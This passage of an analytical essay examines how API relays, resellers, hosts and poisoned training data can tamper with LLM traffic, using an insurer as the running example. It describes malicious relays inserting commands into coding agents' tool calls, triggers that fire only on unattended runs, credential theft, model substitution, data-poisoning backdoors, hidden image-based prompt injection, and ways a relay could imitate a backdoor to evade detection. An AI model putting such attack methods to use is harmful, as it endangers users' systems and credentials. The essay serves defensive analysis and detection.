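The agents also blocked nothing in a further test of more cautious modes. Claude Code has a planning mode that is supposed to read files without changing them, but Fu and colleagues found that only the prompt enforces this. The model normally obeys the prompt, but a call that the relay inserts never passes through the model. In other modes, a second model reviews each action. The agents sent those review requests through the same relay, so the relay could also alter the verdict.

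Fu and colleagues did not test Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly stops to ask the user for approval, so we can't tell from their results how many of the 400 calls a person would have approved. An attentive programmer would surely have refused some of them, including the script in the SQLFluff run, but one who had already approved forty requests that morning might have let them through.

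A user who judged the relay by whether the bugs got fixed would see little wrong. Fu and colleagues compared how often Claude Code completed its task with and without an alteration, using four models. The success rate fell by 0.91 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus.

The allow-list in the table permits only named internet domains and software packages. The reviewing models did somewhat better overall, but Fu and colleagues had to connect them directly to their providers to bypass the relay. Even the best reviewer let through more than a third of the malicious calls. Between 9% and 53% of the calls that reviewers blocked were harmless, depending on the model and the kind of alteration.

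These results all come from three programming tasks, and Fu and colleagues ran each pairing of task and malicious call only once. The most elaborate alteration, regenerating the reply, requires the model's score for every possible next token. A relay that resells a closed model can't normally get those scores, so this threat comes mainly from relays that run open models themselves. I put more weight on the simpler alterations in the table, which require only the ability to edit a message.

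### What 428 relays did to a test agent

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for relays that already tamper with their customers' traffic. They bought access to 28 relays from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free relays from public online communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the paper's full text, describes how the team tested each relay. They registered an account and sent a coding agent's traffic through the relay while the agent worked on tasks involving commands, files and software installation. The agent ran every tool call the relay returned. It did so in a sealed-off test environment that recorded network connections, changed files and unusual processes. A separate AI agent then sorted the suspicious runs into harmless rewriting, possible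 malice and confirmed malice.

The team also planted canaries, which are unique fake links or credentials placed in a message so that their later use proves someone read it. These canaries were credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, and the key to an Ethereum cryptocurrency wallet holding a small sum.

| Behaviour | 28 paid relays | 400 free relays |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
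| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two relays in the second row are among the eight in the first. Liu and colleagues counted an insertion only if the relay had changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. This strict test would miss changes like those Luo and colleagues made, which leave the code working but less secure. The relays in the table may be typical of dishonest relays, or they may just be the easiest to detect.

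The two conditional relays are the most worrying for a client that tests before it buys. One did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other inserted code only when the agent seemed to be running without human approval on a Rust or Go project. A client that tried 40 requests on a Python project would have found nothing wrong with either. Liu and colleagues could discover only the conditions their tests happened to meet, so other relays in the sample may have had triggers that went undetected.

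The credential counts are similarly limited because a planted credential raises an alarm only when someone uses it. A relay that copied it and did nothing would look honest. For the same reason, the method can't show whether anyone copied the ordinary contents of the messages. The use of a credential also doesn't prove that the relay's operator stole it, since the request may have passed through several other companies' relays first.

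Fu and colleagues cite this study as finding 18 relays that abused credentials. They appear to have added the relay that stole from a wallet to the 17 linked to the AWS credentials. The theft was worth less than $50.

The rate was 3.6% for paid relays (one of 28) and 2% for free relays (eight of 400). Paying therefore does not guarantee a safe relay, but a single paid case is not evidence that paid relays are worse.

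### How an honest relay can expose its customers

A well-meaning relay operator may still send traffic to someone malicious. Liu and colleagues ran two further studies of how this happens, in which they acted as the careless supplier.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI API key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that relay operators use. Strangers generated 100 million tokens with it. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and at least one of them contained several other credentials. They couldn't always tell whether a relay operator had used the key directly or it had passed through a longer chain. Either way, whoever controlled the account behind the key could see other people's work.

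In the other study, the researchers set up decoy relays with weak security on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Help Net Security reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Many of these were probably automated scans, but other operators also began to route their customers' traffic through the decoys. The decoys eventually handled about two billion tokens from 440 Codex sessions, and this traffic exposed 99 credentials.

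The users in those sessions had configured a different relay, which forwarded their requests to the decoys. The decoys could have inserted commands into all 440 sessions, and in 401 of them (91%) the agent was running tool calls without asking for approval. Fu and colleagues' experiment suggests what would have happened if a criminal, rather than a research team, had owned the decoys.

The share of programmers who let their agents run unattended may be lower than 91%, because these sessions came from people whose relays used cheap, badly secured suppliers, and such people may be more careless than most. The decoys still show that a client vetting the relay it pays, such as an insurer, also needs to know where that relay buys its access.

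### Twenty relays compared with the official APIs

Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that sell GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Half charged less than the official price, and the rest charged about the same or more. The researchers sent identical requests to the relays and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own APIs, then repeated most of the tests 11 to 18 days later.

Wu and colleagues looked for inserted content by asking for code and installation instructions, 50 times for each combination of relay and model in each round. A program flagged responses with suspicious packages, commands or web addresses, and two people reviewed each one in context. All the flagged responses turned out to be harmless, so there were no confirmed malicious insertions among the 3,332 responses.

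In the first round, four relays returned tool calls in response to requests that explicitly told the model not to use tools. Of these 30 calls, 24 came from a single relay. A fifth relay returned two web search calls although the request had offered no tools. The official APIs returned no such calls, and neither did any relay in the second round.

The 30 calls were harmless, since they named a dummy tool that Wu and colleagues had included in the request. They also may not have been deliberate. The relay might have dropped the ban by mistake while converting the request to another format, or a model further along might have failed to follow it. But a client can't assume that a ban will take effect. If the insurer turns off "issue payment" for a group of claims, its own software should refuse any payment call that arrives for them.

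The clearest discrepancy was in the token counts. On one question, OpenAI's API counted 36 input tokens, while two relays reported 4,416 and a third reported 4,418. In all three cases, 4,224 of those tokens were "cached", meaning the provider had recently processed the same opening text and charges less for it. Altogether, five relays reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API.

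A relay that put its own system prompt in front of every request would produce a fixed block of cached text. The largest surplus, a median of about 59,500 tokens, came from a relay that seems to pass requests through software for programming assistants, which has a long system prompt. But a relay can also report a false token count. Wu and colleagues could see the count but not the text, so they don't claim to know which happened.

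Somebody pays for those tokens in either case. Six relays let customers check their balance, and all six charged the listed prices for the usage they reported, to the cent. One of them was also among the five with large surpluses, so its customers were paying for text they had not sent. An insurer that checked this relay's invoice against its price list would have found no error.

Wu and colleagues also compared answer quality. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times. In the first round, seven of the ten cheap relays differed noticeably from the official API on at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the link with price is only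 suggestive.

Some of the gaps were large. One cheap relay answered 40.9% of the questions for Claude Opus 5 correctly, while the official API answered all of them, and the gap was nearly as large in the second round. The relay may have been selling a cheaper model under a false name, but Wu and colleagues don't claim that it was. A hidden system prompt might also lower the genuine model's score. In an early trial of their own, Opus answered 6 of 40 questions correctly when the prompt contained an instruction about refusals, and 20 of 40 after they removed it.

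Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can miss relays that replace only some of the answers. Wu and colleagues simulated relays that secretly replace some or all of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same company. Their test caught every relay that replaced all the answers, 77.7% of those that replaced half, and only 4% of those that replaced a quarter.

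The results also changed between rounds. Wu and colleagues tested 35 combinations of relay and model twice. Nine looked different from the official API both times, five only the first time and two only the second. Some of these changes were small enough to be noise, but one was too large. A relay that charged the official price matched GPT-6 Astra in the first round and fell about 25 percentage points behind in the second, so a client that tested it only in the first round would have missed the change. Some of the relay's answers claimed that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same question were correct. This would make sense if the relay had begun sending part of its traffic to an older model.

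### Why the two market studies can both be right

Liu and colleagues caught nine relays inserting malicious code, and Wu and colleagues caught none. The difference could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues' overall rate was 9 in 428, or 2.1%. If every relay had that chance of being malicious, the probability that a group of 20 contained no malicious relay would be

$$\left(1-\frac{9}{428}\right)^{20} \approx 0.65$$

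so Wu and colleagues would have found nothing about two times in three, even with a perfect test.

Wu and colleagues' 3,332 clean responses make the evidence look stronger than it is. They calculate that the true rate of confirmed insertions is at most 0.09% of responses, at 95% confidence, if the responses are independent, but warn that they may not be. A relay's operator decides once whether to tamper and applies that decision to thousands of requests, so the number of relays matters more than the number of responses. With 20 clean relays, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 14% of relays, well above the 2.1% that Liu and colleagues report.

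The studies also drew on different parts of the market. Most of the relays in Liu and colleagues' sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and 400 of the 428 were free. Wu and colleagues required an English-language site, public prices and payment by card or PayPal. The two groups of operators probably behave differently, because one who takes card payments has more to lose from exposure than one who posts a free address on a forum.

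A malicious relay might have passed Wu and colleagues' test, which sent separate requests for text and never executed anything that came back. Liu and colleagues' earlier study ran a working agent with tool calls to alter and credentials to steal. In Wu and colleagues' test, a relay that rewrites only genuine tool calls would have had almost nothing to rewrite, and the relay that acted only during unattended work on Rust or Go projects would not have been triggered. Wu and colleagues make much the same point about their own result.

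Neither study supports a figure, such as 2%, for the share of all relays that are malicious. Nobody has a complete list of relays to sample from at random, and both studies left out large companies' private arrangements. Counting relays is also the wrong way to estimate how many people are at risk, because one popular service may carry more traffic than hundreds of free relays together. Neither study weighted its results by traffic.

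An insurer choosing a relay needs to test that particular relay. It can easily repeat Wu and colleagues' comparisons, which would probably expose a crude substitution or an inflated token count. To detect altered tool calls, it would have to imitate its real work closely, with a working "issue payment" tool and enough requests to outlast any waiting period before the relay starts altering calls. Even then, a relay that recognises the insurer's test claims can leave them unaltered and tamper only with real ones.

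## Hosts, insiders, resellers and poisoned data: cases between the two classes

The company that runs a model may not have trained it. An employee may change a model's instructions without permission, and someone outside the developer may plant a backdoor. It is unclear where these cases belong in Pang and colleagues' two classes of attacker. The classification matters to the insurer because a defence against tampering in transit doesn't help if the model already gives bad answers.

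### A sorting test

The test proposed here is new. Suppose the client and the organisation that runs the model could authenticate every message to each other, so that each knew who had written it and that nobody had changed it since. If this would stop the attack, the attack belongs to the channel. Otherwise it belongs to an endpoint, which may be the client's systems or the organisation's.

Let $x$ be the request the client sends and $\hat{x}$ the request the model's server receives. Let $r$ be the reply the server produces and $\hat{r}$ the reply that reaches the client. Authentication guarantees that $\hat{x}=x$ and $\hat{r}=r$, so an attack belongs to the channel if the harm depends on

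$$\hat{x} \neq x \quad\text{or}\quad \hat{r} \neq r$$

If a relay swaps the account number on a payment, $\hat{r}$ differs from $r$, so the attack is on the channel. A backdoored model writes the bad recommendation itself, and the insurer receives it unchanged.

Authentication doesn't stop anyone from reading a message, so for stolen data we also need to ask whether the leak would stop if only the client and the organisation running the model could read the messages.

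The test classifies an attack once the facts are known, but it doesn't help a client discover them. It also doesn't show who is to blame, since an honest company can be the endpoint where an attack happens.

### Resellers and hosts that supply a different model

Resellers are relays that sell access they obtained elsewhere, sometimes by dubious means. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes one that researchers at the identity-security company Okta found advertised on criminal forums. Poison Claude can charge 5% to 15% of Anthropic's price because it routes each customer's request through one of a pool of accounts with free introductory credits. An exposed status page listed 881 users.

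Okta warns that such a service could advertise a leading model and deliver a cheaper one, but it does not report catching Poison Claude doing this. Wu and colleagues compared twenty relays and found results consistent with substitution, though they didn't claim to have proved it.

Substitution by a reseller counts as a channel attack, but only if authentication works in both directions. Suppose the insurer asks for GPT-6 Astra, and the reseller changes the model name to request the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's reply is genuine, so an insurer that checked only whether OpenAI had written it would find nothing wrong. OpenAI could detect the change by authenticating the request, which would show that the insurer had not asked for Luna. But if OpenAI itself answered with Luna and labelled the reply "Astra", every message would pass the check, and the same fraud would be an endpoint attack.

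A host that runs someone else's open weights can do the same. Phala's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), for example, offers a model that DeepSeek trained and Phala runs. A dishonest host could edit the weights before serving them, and Chen and colleagues needed less than 16 seconds to edit a small model that way. Authentication would not help the insurer, because the host would be authenticating its own altered answers. This is an endpoint attack even though the organisation that trained the model did nothing wrong.

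The trainer never receives the request or writes the reply, so the client has no message from it to authenticate. The client therefore can't turn the host into an intermediary by authenticating the trainer instead. The trainer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, but the insurer can't compare that with the file on the host's server.

A host can alter a model without attacking the client. For example, hosts often store weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can make a model slightly worse at some tasks. A client may reasonably want to know about this change, but any complaint would be about quality.

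### An unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

On 15 May 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, reported that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the previous day, someone had modified the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on the social network X. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Users found it bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions.

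xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it had circumvented the company's normal review of prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

The incident is an endpoint case, because authentication would have confirmed that each strange answer came from xAI's servers. But according to xAI, one person with access to the instructions caused it, and neither the company's management nor the people who trained the model intended it.

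That account comes from xAI, which didn't name the person responsible. A company that had ordered the change and then regretted it could have published the same statement. The public evidence shows that the prompt changed and that xAI disowned the change, but not who wanted it.

The bot answered in public, and its remarks were so far off the subject that thousands of people could notice. That would not happen if one line were added only to the insurer's account. Publishing system prompts doesn't fully protect such a client, because an outsider can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

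### Backdoors from poisoned training data

Developers train models on text from the public internet, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports how much an outsider would need to publish to poison a model. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

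They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a fixed trigger, then random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably produce the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 made up about 0.00016% of the training text. That model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, so if an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, it would have taken more than 5,000 documents to backdoor it.

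This makes poisoning look far more practical than it once did, but the experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is easy to teach, easy to notice and of little use to a fraudster. It doesn't show how many documents it would take to teach a model to approve claims from one repair firm, or whether 250 would be enough for the much larger models behind the leading APIs. An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training may weaken the backdoor.

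A backdoor from poisoned data is an endpoint threat, even if nobody at the endpoint is malicious, because the model itself produces the bad answer. Authentication would only confirm that the answer came from the model.

The argument that fear of discovery keeps developers honest also doesn't apply to data poisoning, because the outsider gains from the sabotage while the developer's reputation takes most of the damage. Protecting that reputation gives the developer a reason to filter its data carefully, but it doesn't deter the person who wrote the poisoned pages.

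### Instructions in documents the client submits

When a policyholder hides an instruction in an invoice, the insurer's own software reads the invoice and sends it to the model. The policyholder does not tamper with the connection or the model.

The person who submits the hidden text may not be able to see it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, reports a demonstration by the browser company Brave against Comet, Perplexity's AI-powered browser. Comet lets users paste in screenshots of web pages. Brave put text that people could not make out into an image, and the model read it as instructions. A claims handler who looked carefully at every uploaded photograph could miss such an instruction.

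Here $\hat{x}=x$, because the model receives exactly what the insurer sent. The attack therefore belongs to an endpoint, the insurer. It fits neither of Pang and colleagues' classes, because the policyholder does not intercept a legitimate prompt as their third party does.

The answer would change if the plumber were honest and a stranger had altered the invoice on its way to the insurer. Authentication between the plumber and the insurer would stop that, so it is a channel attack on their correspondence. When the insurer later calls the model, the hidden line is part of a request the insurer really sent. The test applies to a particular pair of parties, and an attack on one channel can reach the next as content that looks genuine.

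### The Dragos canary experiment

The cases so far concern altered answers. The American industrial-security company Dragos ran the largest study of what happens to clients' data, led by its chief research officer, HD Moore. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the team sent nearly two million prompts containing unique canaries to AI providers between July and November 2026.

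According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each request contained a unique web address, a fake login, and a real but empty AWS key. Some also pointed to private code repositories. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which retells a report by Ars Technica, adds that Moore sent each secret only once, to a single provider. Moore could therefore trace any key that was later used to the request that contained it.

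Moore's team also tried to trace where the requests went. They mapped about 2,000 routes by studying error messages passed back through several companies and watching which systems fetched images. Hundreds of the routes included a system they couldn't identify.

Dragos published the results on 19 November and reported three kinds of failure.

**Attackers have broken into hosts.** Data from at least three AI providers reached people who tried to use it. According to Under30CEO, thieves took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October alone. They tested some within hours and made tens of thousands of calls to AWS with them. They looked for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense, and added their own user accounts so they could return. None of the three providers knew about the intrusion until Dragos told them.

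A provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, yet someone still used the secrets in them. Moore concluded that the thieves copied requests at the point where they enter the provider's infrastructure. Whether the thieves were insiders or attackers on the channel depends on what counts as the endpoint. They were inside it if the endpoint is the whole company. If it is only the machine that runs the model, they were on the channel, and encrypting requests all the way to that machine would have kept the text from them.

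Moore sent the same request for the same model through different resellers, put a different credential in each copy, and watched which credentials people used. He concluded that some resellers on a marketplace had logged prompts and passed them to people who then tried the credentials. This leak occurred in the channel, where the marketplace's ordinary logging tools let resellers see and keep the text without breaking in.

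**Privacy settings often gave no visible protection.** Many services offer "zero data retention" (ZDR), a promise not to store requests or replies. From July to October, one Chinese developer's systems opened the secret addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked ZDR or "no data collection". Cybernews quotes Moore's explanation that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop".

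Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the experiment doesn't show that every AI company leaks. Clients also can't learn from it how much else the thieves read. Real customers' requests went through the same compromised systems, and Dragos thinks attackers almost certainly copied those too, but they contained no canaries that could reveal it. Someone who can read requests on a server may well be able to change them, but the experiment didn't look for altered answers, so its results are evidence only of reading.

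### MiniMax as trainer and as host

Moore later told Reuters that the Chinese developer was MiniMax (The Standard, *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*). An internet connection in Singapore repeatedly opened the planted links two to three days after Moore sent them, but only when a request had reached MiniMax's own cloud. The pattern didn't appear when other companies ran MiniMax's models independently.

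Both cases involved the same family of models, so the difference comes from MiniMax's conduct as a host rather than anything it had trained into the weights. An insurer could have used a MiniMax model without this exposure, provided that the host actually ran it.

MiniMax said a security system had collected links from messages that arrived through other providers and opened some of them to check for threats. It said it had kept no full conversations, deleted the stored addresses, and found no evidence in the requests it examined that anyone had disclosed conversations to third parties.

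An automatic checker would explain the regular visits from one place. It less easily explains the link that turned up weeks later in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it, because a person or program had to put it there. In its public statement, MiniMax didn't address the Feishu link or the attempts to download private code that Moore observed after the link-opening appeared to stop on 22 October. Moore's team also saw unusual activity from the Moscow region but couldn't establish that anyone had opened the links from Russia.

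Even if MiniMax's explanation is correct, storing a secret link from a request marked ZDR means keeping part of that request. The motive may have been harmless, but copying the link into another system meant it was no longer secret.

### OpenRouter's response and the hosts' explanations

OpenRouter, the relay that carried Moore's requests, removed three hosts from its service. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, until they pass new checks. It notified customers who might be affected and said its own systems had not been breached. Enter.co reports that OpenRouter will permanently adopt Dragos's method of planting canaries to see whether hosts forward or leak what they receive.

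Enter.co and ITHome, which both draw on BleepingComputer's coverage, identify the three removed hosts as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named them. All three companies published disclosures, but that doesn't prove they were the ones OpenRouter removed. The disclosures also don't fit well with Dragos's count of "at least three" compromised hosts, because Novita described a routing mistake rather than an intrusion.

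| Company | What it says happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | June and July, for MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server and took application credentials | 21 to 22 October, possibly until 8 November, for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 |
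| Novita | Faulty routing sent some requests to MiniMax's official API | 28 May to 11 November, for MiniMax models |
| Atlas Cloud | It forwarded requests to MiniMax, where the planted links leaked | M3, M2.7 and M3.1 Flash |

Atlas Cloud voluntarily withdrew its models from OpenRouter while it ran security tests. It told customers to treat any secret they had sent to the three MiniMax models as exposed.

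Together AI could leak old prompts only because it had stored them. Phala's attacker was on a server that handled live requests. Encrypting messages between client and host would not have prevented either incident, so both count as endpoint failures, although by their own accounts the companies were careless or unlucky rather than malicious.

Novita's case is harder. A client who chose Novita to run a MiniMax model had reason to think that Novita was the endpoint, but Novita relayed some requests to MiniMax. Encrypting messages to Novita would not have helped. Atlas Cloud forwarded requests deliberately and had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep customers' data out of China. In both cases, the text of forwarded requests ended up with MiniMax.

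Phala's breach is the most uncomfortable of the four because Phala sold extra assurance. Its listing for the DeepSeek model offers signed receipts and attestation, which is hardware evidence of what program is running. NEAR AI, which also promises confidential processing, disclosed a similar problem in November. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that ran the models. On 8 November the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI said its protection keeps data from the operator but can't fix a flaw in the software running inside it. No source links this break-in to the ones Dragos found.

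A host can also expose a client through things other than API messages. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given the host Fireworks AI a key to a store of recorded coding sessions. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that Fireworks exposed the key and an attacker copied the store. Some sessions contained passwords, which the attacker used to move through Cursor's other systems and, on 29 October 2026, place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. Authenticating prompts and replies would not have prevented this, because the attacker got in with the exposed key and the recorded passwords.

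### Three roles inside "the developer"

In the basic threat model, one organisation trains the model, sets its hidden instructions and answers the client's requests. These three roles can be split between companies, and any one of them can fail while the other two remain sound.

| Role | What it controls | Failure confined mainly to this role | What ends the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | the training data and the original weights | a backdoor from poisoned documents | retraining or a different model |
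| Instruction-setter | text placed before the client's prompt | the changed Grok prompt | deleting the instruction |
| Host | the servers, the copy of the weights in use, stored requests | the break-in at Phala | securing the servers or moving the model to another host |

Pang and colleagues' definition of the malicious developer covers anyone who trains the model or sets its instructions. It leaves out most of what a host can do, partly because they study altered answers, not stolen data.

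The three roles deserve separate treatment because different companies often hold them, and a company holding just one can change the insurer's answers without altering a message in transit. The division could go further, since NEAR AI's attacker came in through software that other people wrote, and people who publish web pages have some influence over what a trainer's model learns. But every program has suppliers, and a threat model that listed all of them would be of little use.

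An insurer that buys directly from a large developer usually has one company filling all three roles, so it has one contract and one reputation to judge, though a failure in any role still affects it. If it rents an open model through a host, the trainer's reputation covers only the original weights. Someone has to vouch for the host separately, and Novita's customers learned that the host may not be the company that bills them.

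Moore's suggestions for sensitive work include running the model on one's own machines. An insurer that did so would host the model and set its instructions itself, and no outside company would need to read its claims. But it would still use the trainer's weights, with any backdoor they contain, and give the model invoices written by strangers.

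## Whether a client can tell who altered an answer

Suppose the insurer's assistant recommends paying €1,905 for the burst pipe instead of the correct €2,150. An instruction to value water damage at 10% below the invoice would produce the lower figure. The insurer reaches the model through a relay, and either the relay or the developer could have added that instruction. The insurer needs to know which one did, because it would change its route if the relay were dishonest and its model if the developer were.

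### Why the replies alone cannot settle it

The argument here is new. Let $x$ be the insurer's prompt and $s$ the added instruction. Write $M(s,x)$ for the probability distribution of replies from an honest model that reads $s$ before $x$. The insurer receives a sample from $M(s,x)$ whether a developer secretly inserts $s$ or a relay inserts $s$ and forwards both texts to the honest model.

The insurer can ask more questions and choose each one in light of the earlier replies, but every new reply still has the same distribution in both cases. If $T$ is the complete record of prompts and replies, then $P(T\mid\text{developer}) = P(T\mid\text{relay})$, and Bayes' rule gives

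$$\frac{P(\text{developer}\mid T)}{P(\text{relay}\mid T)} = \frac{P(T\mid\text{developer})}{P(T\mid\text{relay})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{developer})}{P(\text{relay})} = \frac{P(\text{developer})}{P(\text{relay})}$$

An insurer that began by thinking the relay four times as likely to be responsible should think the same after reading ten thousand replies.

A relay can imitate a trained backdoor too. It checks each prompt for the repair firm's name, returns "No further checks are needed" when it finds the name, and forwards everything else unchanged. If the real backdoor works only one time in five, the relay can use a random number to match that rate. A developer that runs its own servers can likewise run any program a relay could, including one that swaps account numbers in tool calls.

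The argument rests on three premises.

1. Everything the insurer observes passes through the relay, including token counts, token probabilities and the time each reply takes.
2. The relay can insert $s$ where it affects the model as much as it would if the developer had inserted it.
3. The relay can carry out the rule that decides when to interfere and how.

The first premise is the easiest to break. Some relays forward the client's own provider credential, so the provider bills the client directly. If the provider counts 400 more input tokens than the client sent, something added text before the request arrived. A matching count doesn't rule out tampering by the relay, which may have edited only the reply. A developer could also add its own instruction and leave it out of the count.

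The developer may be able to give its instruction a higher priority than any message the API accepts. If so, the insurer's own system prompt might override a relay's instruction but not the developer's. Whether the override works is still weak evidence of who altered the answer, because a developer could deliberately insert its text at the lower priority available to a relay.

The third premise is harder to defend when the backdoor is complicated. A relay can search for a firm's name with one line of code, but to recognise a writing style or make code slightly less secure, it would need a capable model of its own or extra calls to the honest model. Its imitation might then differ slightly from the original, but the insurer would notice only if it knew what the original looked like.

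The argument concerns only who is responsible. The insurer can still find out that something is wrong, for instance by calculating the payment itself, and it can have good reasons to suspect a free relay with an anonymous owner more than a large developer. To learn more, it needs evidence that doesn't come through the relay.

### Sending the same prompts over a direct connection

The insurer can open its own account with the developer and send the same claims by both routes. It has to send each claim several times, since a model can answer the same prompt differently, and use the same model version and settings on both routes.

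| Where the low figure appears | Likeliest source | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Only through the relay | the relay, or a reseller or host behind it | the developer treats the relay's account differently |
| On both routes | the developer | an error or hidden instruction in what the insurer sends |
| Only on the direct connection | the developer, targeting the insurer's account | the two routes use different versions of the model |

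In the last case the relay happens to protect the insurer, because the developer sees the relay's account and not the insurer's, unless the insurer's system prompt contains its name. The insurer could open a second direct account under an unrelated name to check whether the developer singles it out, but it would also have to remove its name from the prompts.

Delayed behaviour is a bigger problem for this comparison. A relay can start altering answers only after a short test has ended, as one relay in Liu and colleagues' study did, or it can detect the test claims and leave them unaltered.

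The insurer can deal with much of this by choosing real claims at random, after the relay has answered them, and sending copies directly to the developer. The relay cannot know which claims the insurer will check, so the method works for as long as the insurer keeps sampling. It works less well against the developer, which receives both copies and could notice that two accounts have sent the same claim.

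A relay's answers may also differ from the official ones without dishonesty. Wu and colleagues list ordinary reasons such as format conversion, cached responses, and a fallback model that the customer has accepted. An insurer that finds a difference should first check what its contract with the relay allows.

### Comparing with a trusted copy of the weights

If the developer has published the model's weights, the insurer can run a copy on its own machine, where nobody else can add instructions. If the local copy gives €2,150 and the remote service gives €1,905, the cause is probably the host, a hidden system prompt or the channel. If both give €1,905, the insurer should suspect the weights or its own prompt.

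Unlike the local copy, the remote service can treat one account differently from another or wait until testing is over to misbehave. Its good behaviour during a test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave later.

A match also doesn't show that the weights are free of backdoors, because the local copy contains any backdoor that the developer trained into them. The comparison only tests whether the insurer is getting the model it was promised.

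Few clients can run this comparison with the models they most want. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and a large open model needs expensive hardware. A small insurer might rent a server for a day, but it would have to trust the company that owns the server.

### A signed record of what the model received

Suppose the provider signed a statement of the exact request it received and the exact reply it sent. The insurer could compare both with its own records. Any difference would show which message someone had changed in transit. If both matched and the answer was still wrong, the insurer could rule out tampering on the channel for that call.

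The record would be weaker evidence that the developer was not responsible. A developer could sign the request as it arrived and insert $s$ afterwards, which would leave a genuine signature on a record that omits $s$. An auditor would have to confirm that the signed text was the model's whole input.

A signed record covers the disputed call itself, so the insurer doesn't have to infer what happened to one claim from what happened to others. Delayed and account-specific behaviour therefore doesn't weaken it in the way it weakens the other comparisons. Luo and colleagues report that providers do not currently sign their replies this way, though several groups have proposed schemes for doing so.

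### Tests of which model is answering

A relay can also alter an answer by sending the request to a cheaper model. Researchers have developed several tests to detect this. Some identify which known model the replies resemble, and others check only whether two sets of replies come from the same source.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took the second approach. Their test collects replies to the same prompts from a trusted reference, with distribution $P$, and from the service under test, with distribution $Q$. It then estimates how far apart the two distributions are:

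$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y'_P)]+\mathbb{E}[k(y_Q,y'_Q)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P,y_Q)]$$

Here $k(y,y')$ measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is the similarity between the sets. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, the result is zero. The test checks whether a positive estimate could be due to chance by shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and recalculating the estimate each time.

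This test needs only text, so a client can compare the API's replies with those from a local copy of the model or from the official API. With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, and a false positive rate of 5%, it detected altered versions of five open models in a median of 77.4% of trials. The alterations were reduced numerical precision and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. A complete change of model was easier to detect. When the test compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every such change except some between closely related Llama models, where it detected about three in four.

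In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 Llama endpoints at nine companies and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost at most a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this connection and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

Partial substitution weakens the test considerably. If a relay replaces a share $q$ of the replies with those of another model $R$, it follows from the definition that

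$$\mathrm{MMD}\big(P,\,(1-q)P+qR\big)=q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,R)$$

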